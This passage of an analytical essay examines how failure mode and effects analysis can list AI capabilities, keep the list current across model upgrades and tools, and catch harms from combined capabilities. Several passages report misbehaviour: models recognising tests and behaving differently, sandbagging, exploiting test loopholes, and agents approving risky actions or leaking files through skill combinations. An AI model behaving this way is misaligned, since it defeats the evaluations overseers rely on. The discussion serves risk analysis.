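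The theory is appealing because it explains why the average prediction error of language models falls smoothly, following a power law, as developers make the models larger. Suppose the *k*-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. Once a model has learned the first *n* skills, the share of cases that need a skill it lacks is roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. This is also a power law, so many sudden, separate improvements add up to a smooth curve.

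The exponent α determines how long the list is. If α were 0.1, which is near the values researchers measure for language models, a model would have to learn about 1,000 (2<sup>10</sup>) times as many skills to halve the share of cases it can't handle. No analyst could write down a list that grows that fast, and most of its entries would rarely come up.

Michaud and colleagues showed the effect most clearly on an artificial dataset that they had built from separate tasks. For real language models, they grouped next-word predictions that seemed to use the same mechanism and found only tentative signs of the expected frequencies. The theory could therefore be wrong about how models store skills. But FMEA only needs smooth, predictable averages to be compatible with a very long list of capabilities, because that removes the main reason for inferring a short one.

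Automated searches for capabilities also produce long lists. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model set tasks for another, generating thousands of distinct tasks that they then grouped into dozens of broader areas. Both counts describe the same results, and the method gives no reason to stop at either level of detail. The search can continue as long as the first model generates tasks that seem new, but it will miss any task that this model would never generate.

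*EvalTree* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a single count. It uses a language model to label the capability that each question in a benchmark requires, groups similar questions, and repeats the grouping to form a tree. Each branch covers a narrower capability than the one above it and has its own score, so an analyst can find where the model does badly even if the overall score doesn't reveal it. This is probably the most practical answer to the granularity dilemma so far, because the analyst doesn't need to pick the right level in advance. But the tree covers only capabilities that the benchmark's questions require, so it will have no branch involving a token budget if none of the questions involves one.

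One experiment illustrates what a broad entry in a list of capabilities can contain. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven models could work out the unfamiliar laws of physics in 22 simulated worlds by running experiments. To pass, a model had to both predict how particles would move and explain why. The strongest models passed in about half of the worlds.

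The models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions. An FMEA might record only "scientific discovery, 50%", which would suggest that they fail at random. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from further experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model's tendency to fit the data without revising its explanation of the world. "Misses hidden causes" and "fits data without explaining it" would both be good rows in a worksheet. The researchers could find these failures because they had designed worlds that would expose them, and a world with a different oddity might expose another.

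Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" performance. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image. Such failures are easy to list once somebody has noticed them. Nine months later, after using Anthropic's newest model, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps were no longer simple errors and so were harder to describe. If so, better models may have fewer failures and yet be harder to analyse, because an analyst can't write a row for a weakness that nobody can describe.

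### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch has compared its one-number index with models' performance in its own workplace. It gives them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and people grade the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on the grading list.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) compared two models that roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who treated the index as a complete description of the models would have expected similar scores.

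Models that tie on the index don't always have such a gap. In October, Epoch tested the previous versions of both models, and Hong and colleagues reported an average of 65% for each. Their index scores were also close, at 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But these overall scores didn't show that Fable led by 167 to 164 when Epoch calculated the index from software engineering benchmarks alone.

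The tasks come from one organisation with its own idea of good work, so the 17-point gap might be larger or smaller elsewhere. The types of failure are more informative than the size of the gap. Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. It isn't obvious whether an analyst with a list of ten faculties should put that last failure under reasoning, awareness of one's own limits or social understanding, and it may be a propensity rather than a capability.

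The workplace score is also an average, with the same weakness as the index. Hong and colleagues point out that models may earn their 65% on the easier items, and that a person who handed in work of that quality would have to redo it. None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, counts only work that is at least as good as a professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result was 15.8%, for the earlier Claude Fable 5. A single percentage can't distinguish between the reasons the other 84% of projects fell short, which a worksheet would need as its rows.

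### Estimating what a list leaves out

Restricting what the system does can make a list both complete and useful. If a hospital's software sends the model only discharge letters and accepts only short summaries, the analyst can divide that one job into narrow steps and reasonably hope to cover them all. The software must enforce the restriction, because a model behind an open text box can receive any request, even if the box is labelled for a single purpose.

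Where nobody can impose such a limit, an analyst may still be able to estimate how much is missing. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a company draws 1,000 failures at random from its records and sorts them by capability, adding an entry whenever a failure fits none of the existing ones. If 30 entries contain exactly one failure each, the chance that the next failure will need a new entry is about 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The analyst can use this figure as the likelihood for the "other" row, which would otherwise be empty.

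The estimate assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, and it includes only failures that somebody noticed. The share of failures that the list misses may also fall very slowly with more testing. If failures were spread over capabilities as Michaud and colleagues describe for skills, with α at 0.1, the company would need about 2,000 times as many recorded failures to halve that share. The method counts every failure equally, so the missing 3% could include the most harmful thing the model can do.

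## Whether the list survives new models, prompts and tools

An estimate of what a list leaves out holds only while the system stays the same. Developers release new models every few months, and the companies that use them keep editing prompts and connecting tools. Some of these changes affect only what an analyst should write in an existing row, while others make the list of rows wrong.

### Three kinds of change

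In the company that uses a language model to handle invoices, an upgrade might make the model better at something already on the list, such as totals, so that it gets one in 5,000 wrong instead of one in 50. The row for totals keeps its function and failure modes. But staff who see no errors for months will probably stop checking, so a wrong total that a clerk once corrected in five minutes now goes out as a payment. The failure is rarer, but its effect is worse and it is harder to detect.

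The system might also start doing something that no row covers. If the new model can hold a phone conversation, and the company lets it ring suppliers about disputed invoices, the analyst needs a row for those calls because they can fail in new ways. For example, the model could agree to a price that nobody authorised.

Finally, the categories might no longer match how the system works. Suppose the worksheet has separate rows for reading an invoice, finding the order and comparing the two, because the old system did these one after another and saved each result. The new model receives a single photograph of the whole pile of invoices and returns a list of payments. It saves no intermediate results, so nobody can tell which row a wrong payment belongs to.

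| Change | Effect on the list | What the analyst has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A listed capability gets stronger | None | Effects, severity, likelihood, detection and safeguards in the existing row |
| A new capability appears | A row is missing | Write the row and trace its effects |
| A category stops fitting | Rows exist, but failures can't be assigned to them | Redraw the boundaries and match old rows to new ones |

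An increase in a listed capability leaves the list intact, but it can still be the most dangerous of these changes. In the Codex analysis by Khlaaf and colleagues, for example, a better model would have raised the risk rating for weapons without adding a row to the list.

Whether a change counts as a stronger capability or a new one depends partly on how finely the analyst divided the list. The analyst can check by trying to describe the new behaviour's failures in an existing row. If the row's stated function and failure modes still make sense, it needs new entries; otherwise, the list needs a new row.

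### Sudden jumps in larger models

In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether larger models gain abilities without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, on which versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (numerical weights) and then did sharply better. An analyst who had tested only the smaller versions would have had little reason to write a row for arithmetic.

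Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. An exact-match metric gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 59%. A steady improvement in accuracy per digit therefore looks like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

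Later work did not fully settle the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even under smooth metrics. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that training models specially on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases, the researchers could use this to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without special training.

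Smooth metrics and early warnings help only if the analyst has already listed the ability. The dispute was about how the level of a named ability changes, and neither side offered a way to find unnamed abilities. Many harms are also all-or-nothing, like an exact-match score. A burglar who can open only four of the five locks on a safe steals nothing, so steady progress in picking locks can still lead to a sudden first theft.

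### New skills or better use of old ones

A newer dispute is whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives models new skills or only brings out skills they already had. In this kind of training, developers reward a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

The second group points to what happens when a model gets many attempts at each problem. According to Wang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems in a few attempts but fewer in a large number of attempts. Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula: if a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

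Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 95% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 20% to 47.5%. With 100 tries at each problem, the model would almost certainly solve both before the training, but only one after it. The training therefore makes the model more useful to someone who asks once, but possibly less useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

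An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the view that training creates new capabilities. They trained small models on single steps of algebra, then tested them on problems that required several steps. Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they could solve 22.6% of those problems, with an average success rate of about 60%. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and the algebra was artificial, so these percentages may not apply to leading systems.

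Their results are useful for FMEA whichever side is right. Success on the longer problems depended largely on success at each step, so an analyst who tracks the steps can see that a model is getting closer to completing a longer task before it first does so. This works only if the analyst knows which steps the task requires.

Training also made Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models mostly did not get worse. After an upgrade, an analyst therefore has to rerun the tests for every row, including rows for abilities the developer did not intend to change.

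### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because its hacking ability had improved so much. Anthropic says it did not specifically train the model to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. This is a problem for FMEA, which relies on engineers to record design changes so that analysts know what to recheck. No engineer had decided to change the model's hacking ability, so an analyst would not have known from a record of design decisions to reopen the row for hacking.

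That June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence. It separated finding software flaws from exploitation, which is turning those flaws into working attacks. It found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new cyber capabilities abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch, because the number of flaws found also depends on how many people are looking and how much computing time they buy.

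Earlier models could already find and exploit some flaws, so Mythos Preview required higher levels in existing rows rather than a new row. But a worksheet with a single row for "hacking" would have hidden the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. A software company deciding how quickly to fix known flaws needs to know specifically how well models can exploit them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended network, and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Over all its attempts it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The share of attempts that completed the attack therefore jumped from 0% to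 30%, while the average share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would have expected.

### GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in every completed run, by finding routes AISI had not intended.

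In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. If the attempts were independent, the model's success rate under the test conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

Those conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. As Thesis9 points out, the test doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

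GovTech's list would need no new entry for this result, because code execution and computer use already cover the actions involved. On a finer list, it makes more sense to treat the result as a higher level of an existing capability than as a new one. Following a planted route through a weak network and finding a new route through a strong one have different preconditions, which could justify separate rows, but both are attacks on a network and the second is mainly harder.

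The row would still need rewriting. An analyst might have listed the target's ordinary security controls under "existing safeguards". After AISI's result, those controls are weak grounds for rating the likelihood low. The analyst could keep the model's own safeguards and an active security team in that column, but would have to note that the test did not cover them.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026). If the test's designers misjudged how long it would last, an analyst at an ordinary company is unlikely to predict such changes reliably. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

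The ability to tell a test from real use is a clearer case for a new entry. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to do this, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. None of GovTech's 13 capabilities covers this ability. It needs its own row because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which weakens the evidence in all the other rows.

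### Why tests give lower bounds

A model that passes a fair test can do the task under the conditions of that test. If it fails, testers know only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts they gave it. Test results are therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and more work on elicitation may get the same model to do more.

Whether testers find a capability can depend on how many attempts they make. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of failing all of 128 independent attempts, so testers could conclude that it lacks the capability. A user who made 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. This matters most for harmful tasks in which the user loses little by failing and needs to succeed only once.

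A short addition to a prompt can also change the result. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to maths questions raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems. An analyst who tested the model before this prompt was known would have recorded a weak capability, and the entry would then have needed revising even though the model had not changed.

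In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) compared many such improvements, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. To put these on one scale, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most of the techniques, the estimate was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost, so people other than the developer could afford many of these improvements.

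More recent models also do better with tools and larger token budgets. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model scored 92.7% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 99.5% when it could run Python code, which removed more than nine-tenths of the errors. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the budget on AISI's ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget took more money but no extra skill from the person running the model.

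| Study | What changed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues, 2022 | One sentence in the prompt | From 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of maths problems |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2023 | Various techniques after training | Mostly equal to more than five times the training compute |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Access to Python | From 92.7% to 99.5% on a mathematics competition |
| Folkerts and colleagues, 2026 | Ten times as many tokens | Up to 59% better on simulated network attacks |

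The gains from new prompts and tools don't share a unit, and each depends on the task. A calculator won't help a model write a poem, so an analyst can't add a standard margin to every score. It is better to record each result as a minimum, along with the prompt, tools, budget and number of attempts. A later analyst can then see which failed tests are worth repeating.

A lower bound also applies only to the system that was tested. AISI's result gives no lower bound for the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which has its safeguards on. A score can even overstate a model's ability if the model exploited a loophole in the test or saw the answers in training. Models may also deliberately perform below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list tests that still work despite these problems as a research priority.

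### When a tool changes the unit

A tool can raise a model's score, and it can also turn one capability into a different one. In the invoice company illustration, this happens as the company gradually gives the same model more access.

| What the company adds | Resulting capability | Effect of a wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | State the amount owed | A clerk reads the wrong figure and may catch it |
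| Permission to edit the accounts | Record the amount owed | The accounts are wrong until somebody reconciles them |
| A payment tool | Pay the amount owed | The wrong sum leaves the company's bank account |
| Code execution | Write and run programs on the accounts server | Depends on everything the server is allowed to do |

The payment tool adds failures that the original row could not contain, such as paying twice or paying late. It also makes the old failures more serious. An analyst who added a row for payments but left the row for totals unchanged would still list the clerk as a safeguard, even though nobody now reads the figure before the money is sent.

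Code execution is harder to fit in because it overlaps with many other rows. If a program the model wrote makes a payment that goes wrong, the analyst has to decide whether to list the failure under payments or code execution.

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* tells developers to define capabilities for the whole system, so if one agent can run code, the system has that capability. This rule is sensible for updating a list because developers only need to check what has been connected. It also means a list made for the model alone can't stay valid for every product built on it. Khoo and colleagues are right that an organisation can swap one search service for another without changing its list, but adding a tool that allows a new kind of action does change the list.

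### GovTech's changing categories

GovTech's list shows that categories can change even without new abilities. An early version on GovTech's website has 15 capabilities and probably dates from the summer of 2025, since the home page, GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, gives 7 August 2025 as its last update. The December 2025 paper by Khoo and colleagues has 13, and a later, undated web page that mentions GPT-5.2, GovTech Singapore's *Elements of agentic systems*, has 12.

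| Capability | Early web list (15) | December 2025 paper (13) | Later web list (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and problem-solving | Listed | Removed; reasoning is part of the language model component | Removed |
| Agent communication | Listed | Removed; communication protocols come under system design | Removed |
| Natural language communication | Listed | Listed | Merged with multimodal understanding and generation |
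| The other 12 | Listed | Listed | Listed |

The list differs between these versions because GovTech changed its categories, not because agents lost the ability to reason or communicate. The changes are reasonable. Every agent built on a language model reasons to some extent, so a "reasoning" entry does little to distinguish a risky system from a safe one. Many models now handle text, images and sound together, which makes a separate entry for text less useful.

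Such changes still cause work for anyone who has based a worksheet on the list. The three altered categories contained 12 of the 45 capability risks in the early version, although six of those were duplicates. One risk under reasoning was deceptive behaviour in pursuit of other goals, and an organisation with a safeguard against it would need to know whether GovTech had moved, merged or dropped it. A published table matching old entries to new ones would show this.

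### Versions and triggers

Engineers would normally deal with these problems by giving the list a version number and reviewing it whenever something important changes. Pan and colleagues recommend a written reliability case that specifies when it should be updated. They also suggest continuous monitoring, for example by rerunning fixed test questions, called sentinel cases, to detect changes in behaviour.

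An organisation could combine these with triggers from outside the system:

| Trigger | What the analyst reopens |
|---|---|
| A new or updated model | The tests for every row, and the list itself |
| A change to the prompt or document collection | The rows that depend on it |
| A new tool or permission | The list, and the effects of any row that leads to the tool |
| Sentinel cases begin to fail | The affected rows, after a check for unannounced changes |
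| A failure that fits no row | The list |
| A report of a jump in a similar model | Severity, likelihood and safeguards in the relevant row |
| A better method of elicitation | Every row that relies on a failed test |

An engineer can easily detect the first three by comparing the system's current configuration with the previous one. The last two are easy to overlook because they involve no change to the organisation's own system, so somebody has to follow the research and decide which results matter.

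Triggers based only on large new training runs would miss a growing share of the changes. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power to produce an answer.

Systems that change themselves are a harder case. Pan and colleagues discuss systems that use experience to make lasting changes to their own parameters, which can alter both what the systems do and how they improve later. Pan and colleagues would treat each retained change as a repair with its own version number, test the system again, and require independent checks and human confirmation for important changes. An automated suite could rerun a thousand known tests every night, but a person would still have to look for capabilities that none of the tests covers, and that search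 would always be out of date if the system changed every night.

### Whether reviews can keep up

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It based this estimate, published in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff.

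The estimated speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts it at a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

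If a yearly review was frequent enough for a company at the old rate of improvement, it would now need one about every six months to keep the amount of improvement between reviews the same. METR's alternative estimates give intervals ranging from about four to about eleven months. A company that switches between suppliers might prefer the figure for all developers, which gives a little under nine months.

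Another measure, METR's estimates of models' "time horizons", suggests an even shorter interval. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete about half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an update to these estimates, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. It cautions that the measure covers only coding tasks, on which developers concentrate much of their effort.

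METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months, they would have grown by about 65% over that period. An FMEA that took as long could be out of date for a developer's newest internal model before it was finished.

These figures describe how fast known capabilities get stronger. How long the list lasts depends on how often a new model needs a new row or makes an old category useless, which the figures don't show. A model may not need any new rows even if its index score rises by many points, but one new permission could require several. Scheduled reviews are therefore a useful backup, but changes to the system should be the main reason to review the list.

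A trigger for reopening the analysis also has to take effect in time. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If specialists with access to internal data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, an organisation shouldn't rely on capability levels alone to decide when to reopen its analysis. It can also use recorded changes, such as a new model version or payment permission, which are easier to establish than a capability level that people may argue about for weeks.

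A company that uses somebody else's model has a further advantage, because it can often stay on the old version until it has analysed the new one. This keeps its list valid for longer, provided that the supplier still offers the old version and staff don't connect new tools in the meantime. The developer has less room to wait, since its own staff may use new models before the public does. It may also have to shorten its review interval again. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

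## Harms that arise from capabilities in combination

Even if an analyst gives every capability of an AI system its own row in an FMEA worksheet and updates the worksheet after every change, it could still miss harms that arise only when two or more capabilities act together. This is because FMEA mostly treats each failure as the only one in the system. Telephone engineers ran into a similar problem decades ago, when services that worked well on their own caused problems when combined.

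### Features that interfere with each other

When someone calls a busy line, call waiting beeps the phone and keeps the new caller waiting, while call forwarding sends the caller to another number. If a customer has both services, the two conflict. Each works as intended, so an engineer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong.

Software engineers call this the feature interaction problem. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, trace interest in it to the early 1990s, when telephone networks were gaining features on equipment from many manufacturers. They also give an example from WordPress, a program for running websites. One plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and another turns ":]" into a smiley face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it changes the end of the weather tag, and readers see a mangled tag. Anyone who compared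 the two plugins could predict this, but there are far too many plugins to compare every combination.

Kästner and colleagues argue that machine learning makes such problems harder to predict. Their main example, from a 2017 paper by Nushi and others, is a system that uses three models to write captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects it finds, with a confidence score for each. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, then writes 500 plausible sentences using some of the words from that list. A ranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

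For one photograph, the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the photograph showed no computer. The researchers then corrected the detector's output by hand, deleting "computer" and giving full confidence to every object that was really there, including a keyboard and a pair of glasses. The new caption was worse, because it described a person who was not in the photograph, wearing the glasses and holding the bear. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the correction gave more weight to "glasses", and that the language model added a person because it scored a person in glasses as more likely than a teddy bear in glasses.

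An FMEA of this system would probably have a row for false detections, with "improve the detector" as the action. But improving the detector made the caption worse, and the analyst would have found no sign of that risk in the row.

Kästner and colleagues compare the captioning system with software that calculates tax. One component works out a person's income, another works out the deductions, and a third prints the return. Each component has a specification that determines whether its output is right for a given input. An engineer can therefore reason from the parts to the whole. If the income is right, and the deductions are right for that income, the return will be right too. Correcting one component may expose a mistake that already existed in another.

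Nobody has such a specification for the captioning models. An engineer may know that a detector is right 95% of the time, but not which mistakes the language model can tolerate or which correct lists will cause it to write a wrong caption. Kästner and colleagues add that specifications for ordinary software are often weak too, so the difference is one of degree.

An analyst has even less information about how capabilities interact in a general-purpose model than in the captioning system, where engineers can read the list of words that the detector passes on. When a single model reads an invoice, plans what to do and writes the payment instruction, it may pass results from one capability to another inside the network, where nobody can easily inspect them.

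### Supply, masking and joint harm

Capabilities can interact in at least three ways. One can supply what another needs to cause harm, one can hide another's failure, and two can cause harm together even though neither fails.

Recent evidence on supply comes from add-on "skills" for AI agents, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that users install to let an agent do something new. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, paired skills that only look for things with skills that act on them. For example, a file-audit skill, which can't change anything, might find a sensitive file. An access-management skill, which can't identify that file itself, might then change who can open it. In simulated environments, agents did almost no harm with either skill alone, but with both they made a harmful change in up to 33.6% of trials. This figure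 includes only actual changes to the environment, not descriptions of harmful actions.

Masking mainly affects the detection column of a worksheet. In the captioning system, the language model often wrote a sensible sentence even when the detector made a mistake. A company that checked only the captions could overestimate its detector until it replaced the language model. Masking can also mislead people, as with the fluent hospital summary that omits a medicine.

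One skill can also make another seem safer than it is. In another of Xie and colleagues' tests, an apparently harmless security skill produced an endorsement before the agent decided whether to install something harmful. With most of the models tested, the agent installed it more than 80% of the time. In a third test, agents treated advice or audit findings as permission, and the share of risky requests they approved rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

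A weak capability may also mask a dangerous propensity. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents with and without harmless skills on the same requests. Of 151 runs that had been safe without the skills, 50 became unsafe with them. Some agents may have been willing to do the harmful task all along but not known how. But a new ability to finish harmful tasks probably doesn't explain all 50 runs, because in 24 of them the agent did not reach the harmful goal.

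Joint harm most closely resembles the interaction between call waiting and call forwarding, since each capability works as intended. For example, an agent that can both read private files and send messages outside the company can leak those files, but an agent with only one of these abilities can't.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, scanned agent skills from ClawHub, a public registry, for forbidden combinations of abilities. They defined ten, such as reading files together with sending data over the network. Of the 1,520 skills they downloaded, 651 contained none of these combinations. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of them for completing a forbidden combination together.

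Most of the flags were false alarms. The researchers reviewed a sample of 200, each consisting of a pair of skills and the combination it had triggered, and estimated that 18.2% of all such flags were real risks. That still implies about 14,000 real risks in one registry, and nobody could have found them by applying the same rules to one skill at a time. (Some pairs trigger several combinations, so the number of risky pairs is smaller.)

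An agent may not use a risky pair of skills even when it is installed. Wang, Qian and colleagues asked three Claude models to download a program and run it, with an installed pair of skills that made this possible. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. In a separate test of six models from other companies, the models agreed to a similar request in 11 of 18 trials with the risky pair installed, and in 17 of 18 with no skills installed. The pair therefore made the harm possible but did not make the models more willing. A row for a pair of capabilities needs one entry for what the pair allows and another for the model's propensity to do it.

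### Counting the combinations

One response is to examine every combination. A system with *n* capabilities has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more. The table below gives these counts for GovTech's two hypothetical agents, its full list of 13 capabilities, and lists of 15 and 50.

| Capabilities | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
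| 3 (Researcher) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 (Vibe Coder) | 21 | 35 | 120 |
| 13 (GovTech's full list) | 78 | 286 | 8,178 |
| 15 | 105 | 455 | 32,752 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | About 10<sup>15</sup> |

An analyst who spent ten minutes on each combination could examine the 78 pairs from GovTech's list in 13 hours, but would need about 34 working weeks to examine all 8,178 combinations. These counts ignore order, which can matter, as it does with the WordPress plugins. Counting each order separately would double the number of pairs and multiply the number of triples by six.

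The forum post *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* proposes an exhaustive search for risks that combinations of capabilities might enable. Analysts would list risks and 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities, then ask which risks each combination of capabilities might enable, regardless of the system's knowledge or physical abilities. The author prefers this to starting from known risks because it gives analysts less opportunity to confirm what they already believe. The author spent 30 to 60 minutes on the post and invited criticism.

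The search would take one person nearly three years with 15 capabilities, so a team could finish it, but no team could finish it with 50. The author suggests using AI for the analysis, though even a system that examined a million combinations a second would need about 36 years. The author acknowledges that the task may be intractable and suggests starting with the most serious risks and the capabilities that seem most relevant to current systems.

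Once analysts find that a combination of capabilities enables a harm, they could sometimes skip every larger combination that contains it. For example, if planning and persuasion together enable a certain fraud, adding arithmetic will usually not prevent it. But this shortcut fails when the extra capability makes a system safer, as a better understanding of side effects might.

The proposal also records only whether each capability is present, a problem that faster analysis wouldn't solve. A leading general-purpose model has nearly all of the listed capabilities to some degree, so most of the 10<sup>15</sup> combinations describe models that don't exist. An analyst needs to know how strong each capability must be before a particular harm becomes possible. Recording three levels for each of 50 capabilities would increase the number of possible profiles to about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

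If analysts know the rules by which capabilities combine, they don't have to check every combination. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents each rule as a set of capabilities that together unlock another. The analyst starts with the capabilities the system has, adds every capability whose requirements are all present, and repeats this until nothing new appears. A computer can do this quickly even for long lists of capabilities. In an example about booking a trip to Paris, a system that starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile, reaches all 12 on the list in five rounds.

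Spera also proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may be able to reach it together. The proof needs only one rule that requires two capabilities at once, and Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal. Such rules appear to be common. In 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several things at once. (Spera works at Minerva CQ, a company, and has a provisional patent on the method.)

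This approach works better for tools than for reasoning. An engineer can write down that sending a file requires access to the file and a network connection, but nobody has a similar list of rules for what planning, persuasion and knowledge of chemistry make possible together. An analyst would have to discover those rules before a computer could apply them.

### How well models combine skills

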